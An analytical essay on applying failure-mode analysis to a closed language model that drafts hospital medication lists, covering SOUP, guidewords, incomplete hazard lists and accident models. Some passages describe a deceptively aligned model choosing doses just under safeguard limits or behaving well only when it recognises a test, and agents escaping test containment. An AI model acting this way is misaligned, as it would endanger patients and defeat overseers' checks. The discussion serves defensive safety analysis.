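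Nobody could do a piece-part FMEA of the language model, even with access to the weights, because a single weight, unlike a resistor, has no typical ways of failing.

Functional FMEA suits closed parts, although engineers mostly use it on designs that are not yet settled. UK MOD's *Functional Safety Analysis* recommends functional analysis for finding hazards early in a project, before anyone has decided whether hardware, software or a person will carry out a function. The hospital's analysts similarly know what the model should do but not how it does it. In an ordinary project, though, the details arrive later. Under the 1980 standard, analysts can stop at whatever level they have descriptions for, but should go deeper once the descriptions are complete. The hospital will probably never get a fuller description of the model, so its analysts cannot expect to go deeper than their first pass.

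The standard defines a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed" and lists causes separately, so the definition also works for someone who can only observe the part from outside.

The 1980 standard excludes software. In 1994 the US defense secretary, William Perry, told his department to rely more on commercial standards, and an SAE committee wrote the 2001 guide as an update to the 1980 standard. The guide covers software and adds an interface FMEA, which examines the connections between parts. The hospital's failure chain starts at a connection, where a number from the supplier that used to mean "per day" now means "per dose".

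### Software of unknown origin

Engineers have long built products around software they did not write and cannot examine. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls it SOUP, short for "software of unknown provenance". The term covers software not developed for medical devices, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate development records.

The standard allows device makers to use SOUP. If a failure could injure someone, they have to record exactly which version they use, specify what they need it to do and how well, and state what hardware and software it needs to run. They check the supplier's published list of known bugs for any that could contribute to a hazard. They also consider what would happen if the software produced an unexpected result, and under some standards they must assume that it will.

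The hospital could follow the same steps whether or not the standard applies to it. Specifying what it needs from the model and asking what would happen if the model gave an unexpected result are both useful. The version record is reliable only if the vendor is honest about updates. The bug list helps least, because the vendor may not know what triggers a failure. If a calendar program has a bug that occurs on 29 February, a device maker can check whether its product will ever have to handle that date. But a vendor that knows its model sometimes omits items from long lists may not know which lists are affected.

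SOUP also usually has a narrow purpose. A device maker that buys an image-compression program can describe in a paragraph what the program should do, and has little reason to expect it to do anything else.

### A procedure for closed parts

The hospital can combine functional FMEA with the treatment of SOUP in five steps.

1. Draw a boundary around the closed part, at points where the hospital can record everything that crosses it.
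2. State the part's function in terms that someone outside the boundary can check.
3. Apply a set of guidewords to each output to produce failure modes.
4. List every part that receives the output, and trace each failure mode to all of them.
5. Put a safeguard outside the boundary, and make sure it doesn't depend on the part it is guarding against.

The boundary around the model has to include the vendor's filters, because the hospital can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible for what a draft says. The lookups cross the boundary, because the hospital's program carries them out and logs them.

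The 1980 standard asks for a statement of the function that defines what counts as failure for each output, with measurable limits. The hospital might write: "Within 60 seconds, return one line for each drug marked as current in the patient's record, with the drug's code, dose, unit and number of doses a day matching the database."

The wording of the model's function determines where a failure appears in the table. When the supplier changes the unit, the model still performs its stated function, because its draft matches the database. The failure is therefore the database's, since its function is to return the correct doses with their units. If the analysts had written that the model must "return a safe dose", they would have listed the same event as a model failure. They might then have asked the vendor for a better model, which could have copied the same altered record.

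Six guidewords cover most of what can go wrong with an output: absent, wrong, late, excessive, inconsistent, and plausible but false. An output is "wrong" if a reader could spot the error from the output alone, as with a tablet dose given in litres, and "plausible but false" if the error shows only when the output is compared with another source. The difference matters in the fifth step, because a safeguard against plausible errors needs that other source. "Inconsistent" covers both a part that gives different answers to the same question and two records that should agree but don't.

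### The hospital's table

Applying the procedure to the model and the database produces rows like these.

| Part | Guideword | Failure mode | Effect on the parts that receive it | Safeguard outside the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Absent | Draft leaves out a current drug | Checker has no line to check; pharmacist sees a shorter list | Program compares drug codes in record and draft |
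| Language model | Wrong | Tablet dose in litres | Checker compares meaningless numbers | Program accepts only units on a fixed list |
| Language model | Late | Draft arrives after the evening drug round | Nurse works from the old list | After 60 seconds, a pharmacist writes the list |
| Language model | Excessive | Draft includes a drug the patient has stopped taking | Checker passes it because the dose is normal | Program compares drug codes in record and draft |
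| Language model | Inconsistent | Same record gives 5 mg once and 10 mg the next time | Checker passes both | Program requests two drafts and marks any differences |
| Language model | Plausible but false | Usual adult dose for a patient with failing kidneys | Checker passes it; pharmacist sees a familiar dose | Program shows kidney test results beside drugs on a fixed list |
| Drug database | Plausible but false | Unit changes, number does not | Model drafts three times the right dose; checker passes it | Program compares the daily total with a separate reference |
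| Drug database | Inconsistent | Brand-name and generic records for one drug use different units | Draft follows one record and checker the other | Checker refuses to compare doses in different units |

The analysts could write all of this without knowing how the model works, and every safeguard is either code they can read or a routine for staff. The fourth step also fixes a weakness in the earlier FMEA table, where an analyst could list the dose checker as protection against the unit change. An analyst who first lists everything that receives the database record will see that the checker receives it too, so it cannot be assumed to catch the change.

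The two drafts in the fifth row are a weaker safeguard than they look. They can show that the model's answer varies, but if something in the record misleads the model every time, both drafts will contain the same mistake.

The safeguard in the kidney row is weaker still, because it protects only patients who take a drug on the fixed list, and only if the pharmacist reads the test result. The row is also in the table only because somebody thought of kidneys. The guideword "plausible but false" applies equally to a dose that is dangerous in pregnancy or alongside another drug, but the team has to think of those cases itself. Experiments suggest that teams miss many failure modes even in systems they can inspect.

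An ordinary FMEA table also has a column for causes, which tells engineers what to repair. For the model, the hospital could enter only "unknown". Suppose the model leaves out a patient's blood thinner. The record may have been too long, the drug's name may be rare, or a line break may have been badly placed. Each cause would put a different group of patients at risk. The analysts can shorten the record or move the line break and try again, which may narrow down the possibilities, but they can't look inside the model to confirm the cause. Even if they find it, only the vendor can change the model to remove it.

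### Whether the parts stay separate

The hospital also needs to know whether these descriptions still hold when the parts run together. Suppose its programmers start sending the model each patient's allergy notes along with the medication record. The model's function and the failure modes in the table stay the same, but the model may now omit drugs more often, because any part of its input can affect any part of its output. The pharmacist may also compare lists less carefully once the program marks differences automatically. The hospital can keep its descriptions of how each part might fail, but it shouldn't assume that a failure rate measured in one arrangement applies in another.

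When the parts of a system are badly connected, it can be difficult even to observe the failures of one part. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in sets of invented audit documents and gave them to an early-stage AI system whose components they knew were poorly connected. Over 220 runs on 120 sets of documents, they could not tell the results for sets with planted errors from the results for clean sets, because faults in the connections, including one that occurred in every run, hid the difference.

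The same team sorted its monitoring alerts by severity, using levels adapted from FMEA. The rules sent 10,210 minor findings to automatic tracking and 243 more serious ones to people, cutting the number to be read 43-fold. This doesn't show that people received the right ones, because the planted errors had not been distinguishable. Most of the paper's contributors work for Reins AI, and the results come from a single artificial test. Still, the results are a good reason for the hospital to test its connections before it tries to measure how often the model is wrong.

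### Safeguards outside the part

Placing a safeguard around an AI component is a common idea in safety engineering. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) assumes a step after the model that prevents, detects or compensates for its errors, and advises analysts to look for factors that could make that step less effective. The hospital dose checker's reliance on the supplier's database is one such factor.

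*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tests the idea in simulation on a train whose AI component recognises signals. One safeguard, called a safety shield, stops the train if the AI detects no signal where one is known to be. In runs without any safeguard, the train always stopped for a signal that wasn't there, and never got far enough to meet a real one. With safeguards, the train could still run past a signal the AI had missed, in situations that the shield did not cover. The likelihood of a dangerous situation remained high, perhaps because the AI model built for the experiment was imperfect.

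The shield, like the hospital's separate dose reference, gets its information from a source other than the AI. It can't help with anything that source leaves out, and the hospital's list of kidney drugs has the same limit.

### Adaptations for AI

Several groups have adapted failure analysis to AI components, and they differ in what they examine.

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, apply process FMEA to the development of a model. Manufacturers use this method to find out how each step on a production line could go wrong. The paper covers eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model. Developers use guidewords such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to identify possible failures at each step, and a template pairs these failures with common precautions. At the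 data validation step, for instance, corrupt records could lead to a badly trained model, so the template lists checking the data against a schema as a precaution.

Some of the remedies only loosely match the problems they are paired with. For wrongly scaled data, the suggested remedy is to automate the creation of new input features, which would not obviously fix the scaling. The larger difficulty for the hospital is that only the vendor could fill in the table. The hospital could ask to see it as a form of outside-the-box access, and would learn something about how careful the vendor was, but not what the model does with "mg per dose". The method is still a proposal, and Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work.

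Component fault and deficiency trees are closer to what the hospital needs. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a presentation of work at Siemens, Zeller starts with an existing technique that gives each component its own small fault tree. Each tree links failures at the component's inputs to failures at its outputs, and analysts join the trees along the system's connections. Ordinary fault trees deal with things that break, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian while working exactly as its developers built it. Zeller therefore adds "deficiencies", each of which combines a weakness with a condition that triggers it.

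Suppose the hospital's model tends to confuse drugs with similar names. The confusion causes trouble only when a record contains such a name. With multiplication for AND and addition for OR, as before, the model's part of the tree might read:

Wrong dose in draft = (R × N) + (W × T)

R is a wrong record from the database, and N is the model's failure to question it. W is the tendency to confuse names, and T is a record that triggers it. This description fits the hospital's failure chain better than a tree of broken parts does.

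*STEAM & MoSAFE (2023)*, a paper on automated driving, divides such weaknesses into those of specification and those of performance. If nobody told the assistant to give doses per day, the weakness is in the specification, and the hospital can correct it itself. If the assistant was told to and sometimes doesn't, the weakness is in its performance.

Siemens has tried the trees on a small scale with PANORover, which Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck (2021), in *PANORover*, describe as a self-driving toy. It measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, recognises pedestrians with a neural network and brakes automatically. The analysts traced the causes of two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, and Zeller concludes that the method is feasible and shows where safeguards are missing. The lessons he lists concern how convenient the modelling is, and none covers how the trees compare with failures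 of the actual vehicle. He also says there is no way yet to quantify deficiencies. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) proposes the same trees for a driverless train.

The newest of these methods covers AI agents, which can use tools and take actions by themselves. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) present an "AI-FMEA" of twelve failure modes, with typical causes, signals that would reveal them and controls. For unsafe actions, the causes include excessive permissions, and the signals include attempted deletions. The controls include giving the agent only the access its task requires (least privilege) and an independent gate that checks each action.

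One of their examples closely resembles the hospital case. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no component seems to have failed when examined separately. Yet someone using their table could easily miss the changed unit. It lists two signs of a failing tool, a jump in errors and longer sequences of steps, and a lookup that returns "300 mg per dose" produces neither. In another row, they recommend validating the schema, which would catch the change only if the hospital had recorded the permitted unit for each drug.

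The AI-FMEA is also untested. None of the paper's three case studies applies the table. They cover self-driving cars whose automation disengaged, an image classifier under attack, and simulated errors in a car's perception. Pan and colleagues consider measures such as limiting an agent's actions to be sound practice, but they say nobody has yet measured how these measures affect reliability in the field.

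### When the function has no limits

All of these methods need someone to specify what the part is for. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can often clearly specify and bound failure modes, but that this isn't true of the most capable AI systems, which are general-purpose and operate in open-ended environments. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts and focuses on catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

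The objection also applies to the hospital, though less severely. The vendor's model can write a sonnet or a computer program as well as a medication list, and nothing in the model restricts it to medication lists. A draft might include "Dose already confirmed with the ward consultant" when no such conversation took place, and the pharmacist might then approve a dose they would otherwise have questioned. An analyst could file this under "plausible but false", but only after thinking of it. The guideword is too general to suggest the case, just as "something else goes wrong" would be, and a row is useful only when it is specific enough for the analyst to trace what happens next.

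Analysts can argue that they have considered every output of a part with a narrow function, such as a valve, which can be open, closed or somewhere in between. But the possible texts of a medication draft are practically endless, so the hospital's eight rows can cover only a selection of them.

### A failure mode with no visible sign

One of Touzet and colleagues' example rows is particularly hard to use. Its failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. They list the cause as training that rewards outputs for tricking human reviewers, and the effect as the system taking harmful actions nobody asked for. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low, since "by definition, the deception is not obvious".

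Under the 1980 standard's definition, this is closer to a cause than a failure mode, because there is nothing to observe until the harm begins. The standard has a category for undetectable failures, meaning those an operator has no means of noticing. But if the operator can't tell that a backup valve is stuck, a mechanic can usually take it apart and look. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a model's aims, even with access to the weights.

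The scores don't help much either. On the usual scales, severity and detection would both score 10. If an occurrence of "low but non-zero" scores 1, the product is 100, less than the 140 the hospital gave a missing drug. If it scores 3, the product is 300, nearly twice the score for the unit change. Touzet and colleagues say that the "extreme criticality score" justifies more investment in measuring and reducing the risk. The severity alone may well justify that, but multiplying the scores adds only a guess about occurrence.

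A functional FMEA avoids part of the problem because it starts with outputs. A patient who receives 900 mg instead of 300 mg is in the same danger whether a supplier changed a unit or a model intended harm. A limit on the daily total stops the overdose in either case, and the hospital can install it without first determining the model's intent.

This works less well against a model that adapts to the safeguards. Accidental overdoses come in all sizes, so a limit catches many of them, but a deceptive model could choose doses just below the limit for the patients least able to tolerate them. It could also draft perfect lists whenever it recognised a test. The hospital has no particular reason to suspect its assistant of this, but if it did, it could take little reassurance from past test results and would have to rely mostly on the safeguards for outputs that are plausible but false, which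 are the weakest in the table.

### Narrowing what the part can do

A good reply to the objection about open-ended functions is that analysts don't have to accept everything a model can do. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, and limiting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". These limits must be permissions and checks that the agent cannot switch off, because the model might not follow an instruction.

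The hospital can do this without the vendor's help. Its program can accept only lines with a drug code from the hospital's list, an allowed dose of that drug, and a frequency of one to four doses a day. It can let the model look up drugs, but not change records, send messages or approve anything. The invented sentence about the consultant never reaches the pharmacist, because the accepted format has no place for free text.

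If the hospital stocks 1,500 drugs and allows 20 doses of each, the model can produce 1,500 × 20 × 4 = 120,000 different lines. Pharmacists can set a daily maximum for each drug from a separate reference, which takes 1,500 decisions, and the program can then reject every line above it. For each drug, the analysts then know the largest daily dose the assistant can show a pharmacist, whatever happens inside the model.

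They don't know whether the line is right for the patient. Every remaining line suits somebody, but a permitted dose of the wrong drug can still kill. Combinations are also harder to check, because 1,500 drugs make more than a million possible pairs. That is too many for the hospital's pharmacists to review, so the hospital would probably buy a program to check for dangerous interactions, and that program could easily be another closed component.

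The limits also have to work as intended. Pan and colleagues discuss recent security tests in which AI agents reached real systems outside the test environment, which they attribute partly to exposed network paths and excessive permissions. The people running those tests believed they had contained the agents, too. The hospital's assistant has far fewer routes to outside systems, and the code that confines it is short enough to review line by line, so the reply is much more convincing here than for an agent that needs broad access.

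Narrowing the output also makes the assistant less useful. If it can return only codes and numbers, it can't report that the patient's daughter says he stopped taking a drug in March. The hospital might display such notes in a separate box that the program never acts on, but the pharmacist would still read them, and some could be false.

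## How complete a list of failure modes can be

The second premise of failure analysis is that analysts can make a complete list of the failures that matter. Whether the hospital's eight-row table is complete depends on what "complete" means.

A list of categories can be complete by construction. Every draft either arrives on time or doesn't, and every draft that arrives either matches what the patient should receive or doesn't. Analysts who use these categories can truthfully claim to have covered everything, but a category as broad as "the draft is wrong" doesn't help them choose a safeguard. A specific case does, such as "usual adult dose for a patient with failing kidneys", but logic can't establish that a list of such cases includes every harmful one. When a safety report claims systematic coverage, readers need to know whether the claim is about the categories or the cases.

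Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether an analysis has left out failures that matter. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) distinguish it from parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers in an analysis, and modelling uncertainty, which concerns its structure. They say analysts can hardly quantify completeness uncertainty and can only describe it, for instance by listing the events each analysis includes. An analyst can give a range for how often a pump fails, but not if they never thought to include the pump.

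### Two teams, one antibiotic process

Analysts can test a list of failure modes by having a second team analyse the same system separately, or by comparing the list with what goes wrong in practice. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes research that did both in two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. In 2009 the researchers recruited two teams, 14 people in all, to carry out separate FMEAs of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The participants worked in the hospitals where this process took place, so no part of it was closed to them.

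Both teams divided the process into five similar steps, and each listed 50 failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, so each team missed 33 of the 83 found in total. Their scores for severity and detection also differed markedly, as did the products of the scores, so they would have told the trust to fix different things first.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch carries the mark. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it found 34% of all the failures there were, then:

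Total ≈ 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

That would leave about 64 failures on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. Two groups of hospital staff tend to notice the same obvious problems, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant reports, 13 described types of failure that the teams had identified. Of the other nine, two concerned a prescription for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein, and seven concerned omitted doses. Staff reported omitted doses more often than any other failure, but neither team had listed them.

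The reports are a poor sample of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. So 13 out of 22 is not a reliable estimate of the share of failures the teams found, although the reports show that the teams missed a common one. The researchers also asked 56 colleagues who had not joined the teams to review the lists. Only three replied, all senior doctors, and one pointed out several gaps, including checks for allergies and a record of the patient's weight.

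The study recommends that teams consult audits and incident reports as well as their own experience. This is easy to do, and the invented hospital should do it for the parts of the process that already exist. It helps less with the assistant, which the hospital has not used before. Other hospitals that use the vendor's model may have had incidents, but they may not have published them or even known that the model was involved.

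### Several teams at one chemical plant

Chemical engineers have run similar comparisons on chemical plants. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, describe a European exercise from 1988 to 1990 in which 11 teams analysed major hazards. Their results differed greatly, and the organisers could not trace the reasons in enough detail. The European Commission then part-funded a second exercise, ASSURANCE, to find the causes of such differences.

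Seven teams took part, including the UK's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch institute TNO. Each analysed the same ammonia store, which had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a station for road tankers. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions. Some worked backwards from an accident, some used HAZOP or similar methods, and others divided the plant into areas and went through checklists.

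Lauridsen and colleagues report that the teams' selected scenarios differed substantially in detail, but that all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events. The plant itself may explain why they did much better than the antibiotic teams. Ammonia harms people outside the plant mainly by escaping, and it can escape only from the tanks, pipes and connections on the drawings. A team that works through the drawings will reach all of them, but there is no such drawing of the ways a language model can get a medication list wrong.

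The exercise also compared the teams' lists with one another. This comparison could not have revealed an event that all seven teams missed, just as the overlap between the antibiotic teams could not have revealed the omitted doses.

### The Reactor Safety Study

An incomplete list of failure modes does more damage when the probability estimated from it looks precise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It took three years and cost $3 million.

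The Reactor Safety Study had to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened. According to the NRC's own history of the study, some officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, natural and man-made. Limited data made the calculations uncertain, but the executive summary presented the very low probabilities with more confidence than the analysis supported.

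After critics attacked the figures, the commission set up an outside review in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group's 1978 report praised the study's methods but called some of its calculations "indefensible". Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group was sure the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, but had no reason to think it had overstated or understated the risk itself.

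Missing scenarios can make a fault tree's error range too narrow. Analysts calculate this range from the ranges of the numbers in the tree. An accident sequence that nobody drew adds nothing to the total or its range, however carefully analysts treat each number. Omissions also make the total too low, while cautious assumptions elsewhere make it too high. A reviewer can therefore be confident that the range is too narrow without knowing whether the total is too high or too low.

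### What closed internals add

The antibiotic teams and the chemical engineers could examine everything they analysed. An analyst who can read a program also knows which inputs can affect its result. The first version of the hospital's dose checker, for example, only compares a dose with a maximum, so the patient's name, age and other drugs can't affect the result. Four tests cover nearly every way the rule can behave: a dose below the maximum, a dose equal to it, a dose above it, and a dose with no maximum.

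Nobody can narrow down the model's inputs like this, because any part of a record can influence the draft. Even if only 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient mattered, such as whether they are pregnant or have kidney disease, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. If the hospital ran 1,000 invented records a night, it would need almost three years to try each combination once, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

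Testers can do better by covering every pair of facts instead of every full combination. A dozen well-chosen records are enough to do this, with pairs such as pregnancy and kidney disease. These tests would expose a model that goes wrong whenever two particular facts occur together, provided the hospital repeats each test often enough to allow for varying answers. They could easily miss an error that also depends on a third fact.

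Test results also contain a clue to how many kinds of failure are still to come. Suppose that 200 altered records produce 30 wrong drafts, and that when the analysts sort these by type, six of them are the only example of their type. A rule that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next wrong draft will be of a new type:

Chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all failures seen = 6 / 30 = 20%

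If every type had turned up several times, the estimate would be close to zero, and the analysts could reasonably stop testing records of that sort. But the estimate applies only to records drawn in the same way as the test records. If all 200 had altered units, the analysts would learn nothing about unusually long records or rare drugs. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, and the next new type could kill a patient.

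The hospital has no such estimate for inputs unlike any it has tested. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that tests can establish only a lower bound on an AI system's capabilities, because a tester who fails to bring out a capability has not shown that it is absent. They expect that in most cases testers will bring out less than the system can do. Similarly, a hospital that has never seen the model invent a conversation with a consultant may not have used the input that would produce one.

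### Listing hazards from a taxonomy

Wisakanto and colleagues, of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, propose a less haphazard way to list the failure modes of AI systems. Their framework, PRA for AI, is meant for general-purpose AI and society-wide harm. They choose breadth over detail, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors work from a taxonomy with four broad categories:

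- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or recognising patterns.
- Domain knowledge is what it has information about, such as human psychology or weaknesses in software.
- Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
- Impact domains are where the harm falls, whether on individuals, society or the natural world.

Each category branches into narrower entries, down to individual hazards. The example in the right-hand column applies the five levels to the hospital's changed unit.

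| Level | What it contains | Possible entry for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect category | One of the four categories | Affordances |
| Aspect group | A major division of the category | Outside data sources |
| Aspect | A specific characteristic of the system | Lookups in the drug database |
| Hazard cluster | A group of related hazards | Records whose meaning changes |
| Hazard | A single hazard | "mg per day" becomes "mg per dose" |

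The framework then gives assessors several ways to find hazards. In bottleneck analysis, they raise one aspect of the system to its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. The hospital could try this with the assistant's ability to write convincingly. A pharmacist who would otherwise question 900 mg a day might accept it if the assistant gave a fluent and seemingly well-informed explanation. The hospital's table does not include this failure mode, and the analysts might not have thought of it by going through guidewords.

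Assessors also look for both incompetence hazards, where a system fails at something people want it to do, and competence hazards, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Most of the hospital's rows describe incompetence hazards. A competence hazard could arise if the vendor had trained its model to produce lists that pharmacists approve without changes, because the model could achieve this by leaving out the drugs that tend to raise questions. Wisakanto and colleagues consider competence hazards harder to predict and expect them to cause greater harm. They also have assessors examine pairs of aspects to catch failures that arise only when the two interact.

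Assessors trace the chain between a hazard and its consequences in both directions. They work forward from something the system can do, asking where it might lead, as in an event tree, and backward from a harm, asking what would have to happen first, as in a fault tree. Backward tracing might have helped the antibiotic teams, who followed the process from prescription to monitoring and asked what could go wrong at each step. A team that had started from "the patient's infection gets worse" would soon have had to consider patients who never received the antibiotic.

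### What the framework can claim

Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, and they describe their approach as structured sampling. They aim for comprehensive coverage only in the top three levels of their taxonomy. The hazards at the bottom are examples, and assessors must add to them for each system they assess.

They also warn that assessors may focus on the examples supplied and overlook stranger possibilities, that the framework can't fully deal with risks nobody has imagined, and that restricted access to closed commercial systems can make an assessment much worse. Assessors decide when they have sampled enough hazards for an aspect, and must write down why. This lets others criticize the decision, which is an improvement on most lists, but it doesn't give assessors a way to test whether they were right to stop.

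As evidence, the paper reports favourable comments from risk experts who reviewed the framework during development and liked how it breaks down complicated scenarios and traces chains in both directions. Such comments can help improve a procedure, but they don't measure how many hazards it finds. The paper leaves measuring coverage and consistency to future studies, which could use the records that assessors keep in the framework's workbook.

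The antibiotic research suggests how such a study could work. Several teams would assess the same AI system, half of them with the taxonomy and half without, and the researchers would compare the lists. They should expect more agreement among the teams with the taxonomy, but this alone would prove little, because those teams might have copied the same hazards from it. The researchers would also have to check the lists against a record of real incidents that none of the teams had seen.

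Analysts could give language models the same test. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using them to suggest hazards, with people selecting from the suggestions. A model can write 500 rows in a few minutes, so the length of its list is even weaker evidence of completeness than the length of a human team's list. A more informative measure would be how many valid failures it adds to the experts' list and how many known incidents it misses. Jackson and colleagues point out that when models stand in for experts in estimating risks, the training data heavily shape the answers. A model might well be good at recalling published failures but poor at finding those specific to one hospital's database.

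### A total that is closer to a lower bound

An incomplete list affects what a total can mean:

True risk = risk from listed scenarios + risk from unlisted scenarios

The second term can't be negative, so if the estimates for the listed scenarios are correct, their sum is the least the risk could be. Jackson and colleagues draw this conclusion from their expert workshop. Since AI risk models cover only a selection of scenarios, many may in effect produce lower bounds. The paper's contributors include Wisakanto, so the point doesn't come from opponents of listing hazards.

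A list of failure chains gives only a lower bound on harm, so it can justify rejecting a system but not approving one. Suppose the hospital's listed chains add up to three harmful overdoses in ten years. If the hospital tolerates no more than two, the assistant fails, because unlisted chains can only add to the total. If the limit is five, the assistant passes only if all the unlisted chains together cause no more than two, which nobody has shown.

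The listed estimates may be too high, so their sum is not a strict lower bound. The antibiotic teams expected most of the failures they scored to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. An analysis that omits some scenarios and overestimates others could produce a total that is too high or too low.

Of the 22 antibiotic incidents, 13 were of listed types. For common, minor failures, multiplying a total based on the lists by 22/13, or about 1.7, may therefore be a reasonable rough correction for the missing scenarios. Nobody knows the right multiplier for rare, fatal failures. The incidents that Shebl and colleagues matched with the lists had caused no harm or minor harm, and three years of reports from two hospitals give little information about a failure that kills someone once in a century.

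Jackson and colleagues add that the field has no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attacks. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no historical counterparts to check a list against. They conclude that such totals are poorly suited to setting safety thresholds or giving assurance, because both need an upper bound or a worst case.

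### Can an incomplete list still rank safeguards?

Jackson and colleagues still think lower bounds are useful for comparing interventions. Two risk models may give very different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of safeguards by value, and the ranking is mostly what a hospital with a limited budget needs.

The chemical-plant exercise offers some support. Lauridsen and colleagues had the teams assess a common set of accidents, and their estimates of how often each would happen differed widely. For a break between a ship and the arm that unloads it, the estimates ranged from about once in 170 years to once in 240,000 years. Some of the differences came from what each team chose to include, such as the length of one pipe, which ranged from 5 to 1,500 metres. Still, four of the six teams that calculated probabilities ranked the break at the ship as the most likely accident, and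 all six put the rupture of a road tanker's tank among the least likely.

The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident could happen. Its ranking was almost the reverse of the others', with the tanker among the most likely accidents and the ship among the least. Lauridsen and colleagues comment that counting barriers is not enough without judging how good each one is. The agreement among the other six teams may therefore be partly due to their similar methods.

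The two antibiotic teams used the same method, but their priorities still differed. Shebl and colleagues attribute this partly to the risk priority number itself, which is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores. A severity score of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores treats a ranking as if it were a measurement. This makes the number an unsound way to rank failures, even when the list is complete. For example, severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to the severity raises the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

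Better arithmetic would still leave the question of what the missing failures do to the ranking. Suppose the hospital's listed failures cause 10 harmful errors a year. A separate dose reference would prevent six of them and an automatic comparison of drug codes would prevent four, and the hospital can afford only one. Suppose also that unlisted failures cause another *U* errors a year, and that the dose reference would stop 10% of these and the code comparison 60%. The errors prevented are then:

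- Dose reference: 6 + 0.1*U*
- Code comparison: 4 + 0.6*U*

The dose reference is the better choice only if *U* is below 4, which is 40% of the listed total. For the antibiotics, there were nine incidents of unlisted types and 13 of listed types, so the unlisted incidents equalled 69% of the listed total. If both safeguards stopped the same share of the unlisted errors, *U* would not affect the ranking. But many of the missed failures can be of the same type. Seven of the nine unlisted incidents were omitted doses, so a safeguard against omissions would have been far more useful than one would expect from the teams' lists.

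The reply is therefore stronger when the safeguards work in similar ways, such as two versions of a dose limit, than when they protect against different kinds of error. In the second case, the hospital can vary *U* and the two percentages to see how easily the order changes. It can also give extra credit to safeguards that act on a dangerous result whatever its cause, because they will stop some failures that nobody listed.

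The list can also grow after the assistant goes into service. If pharmacists record why they send each draft back, the analysts can compare those reasons with the table every month and add a row for anything new. The analysts will learn only about errors that pharmacists notice, so a wrong dose with a green tick beside it could stay off the list until it harmed a patient.

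## Whether accidents follow chains at all

The third premise of failure analysis is that analysts can trace a failure from one part to the next until a safeguard stops it or somebody gets hurt. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that many accidents don't happen this way. She accepts that chains of events work well for describing failures of physical parts and fairly simple systems, but doubts that they can describe systems in which software, people and organisations constantly affect one another.

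### Accidents in which no part breaks

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was expected, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

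Leveson describes a similar accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. But a catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

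In both cases every part met its specification, so more reliable parts would not have helped. The same is true of the hospital's overdose.

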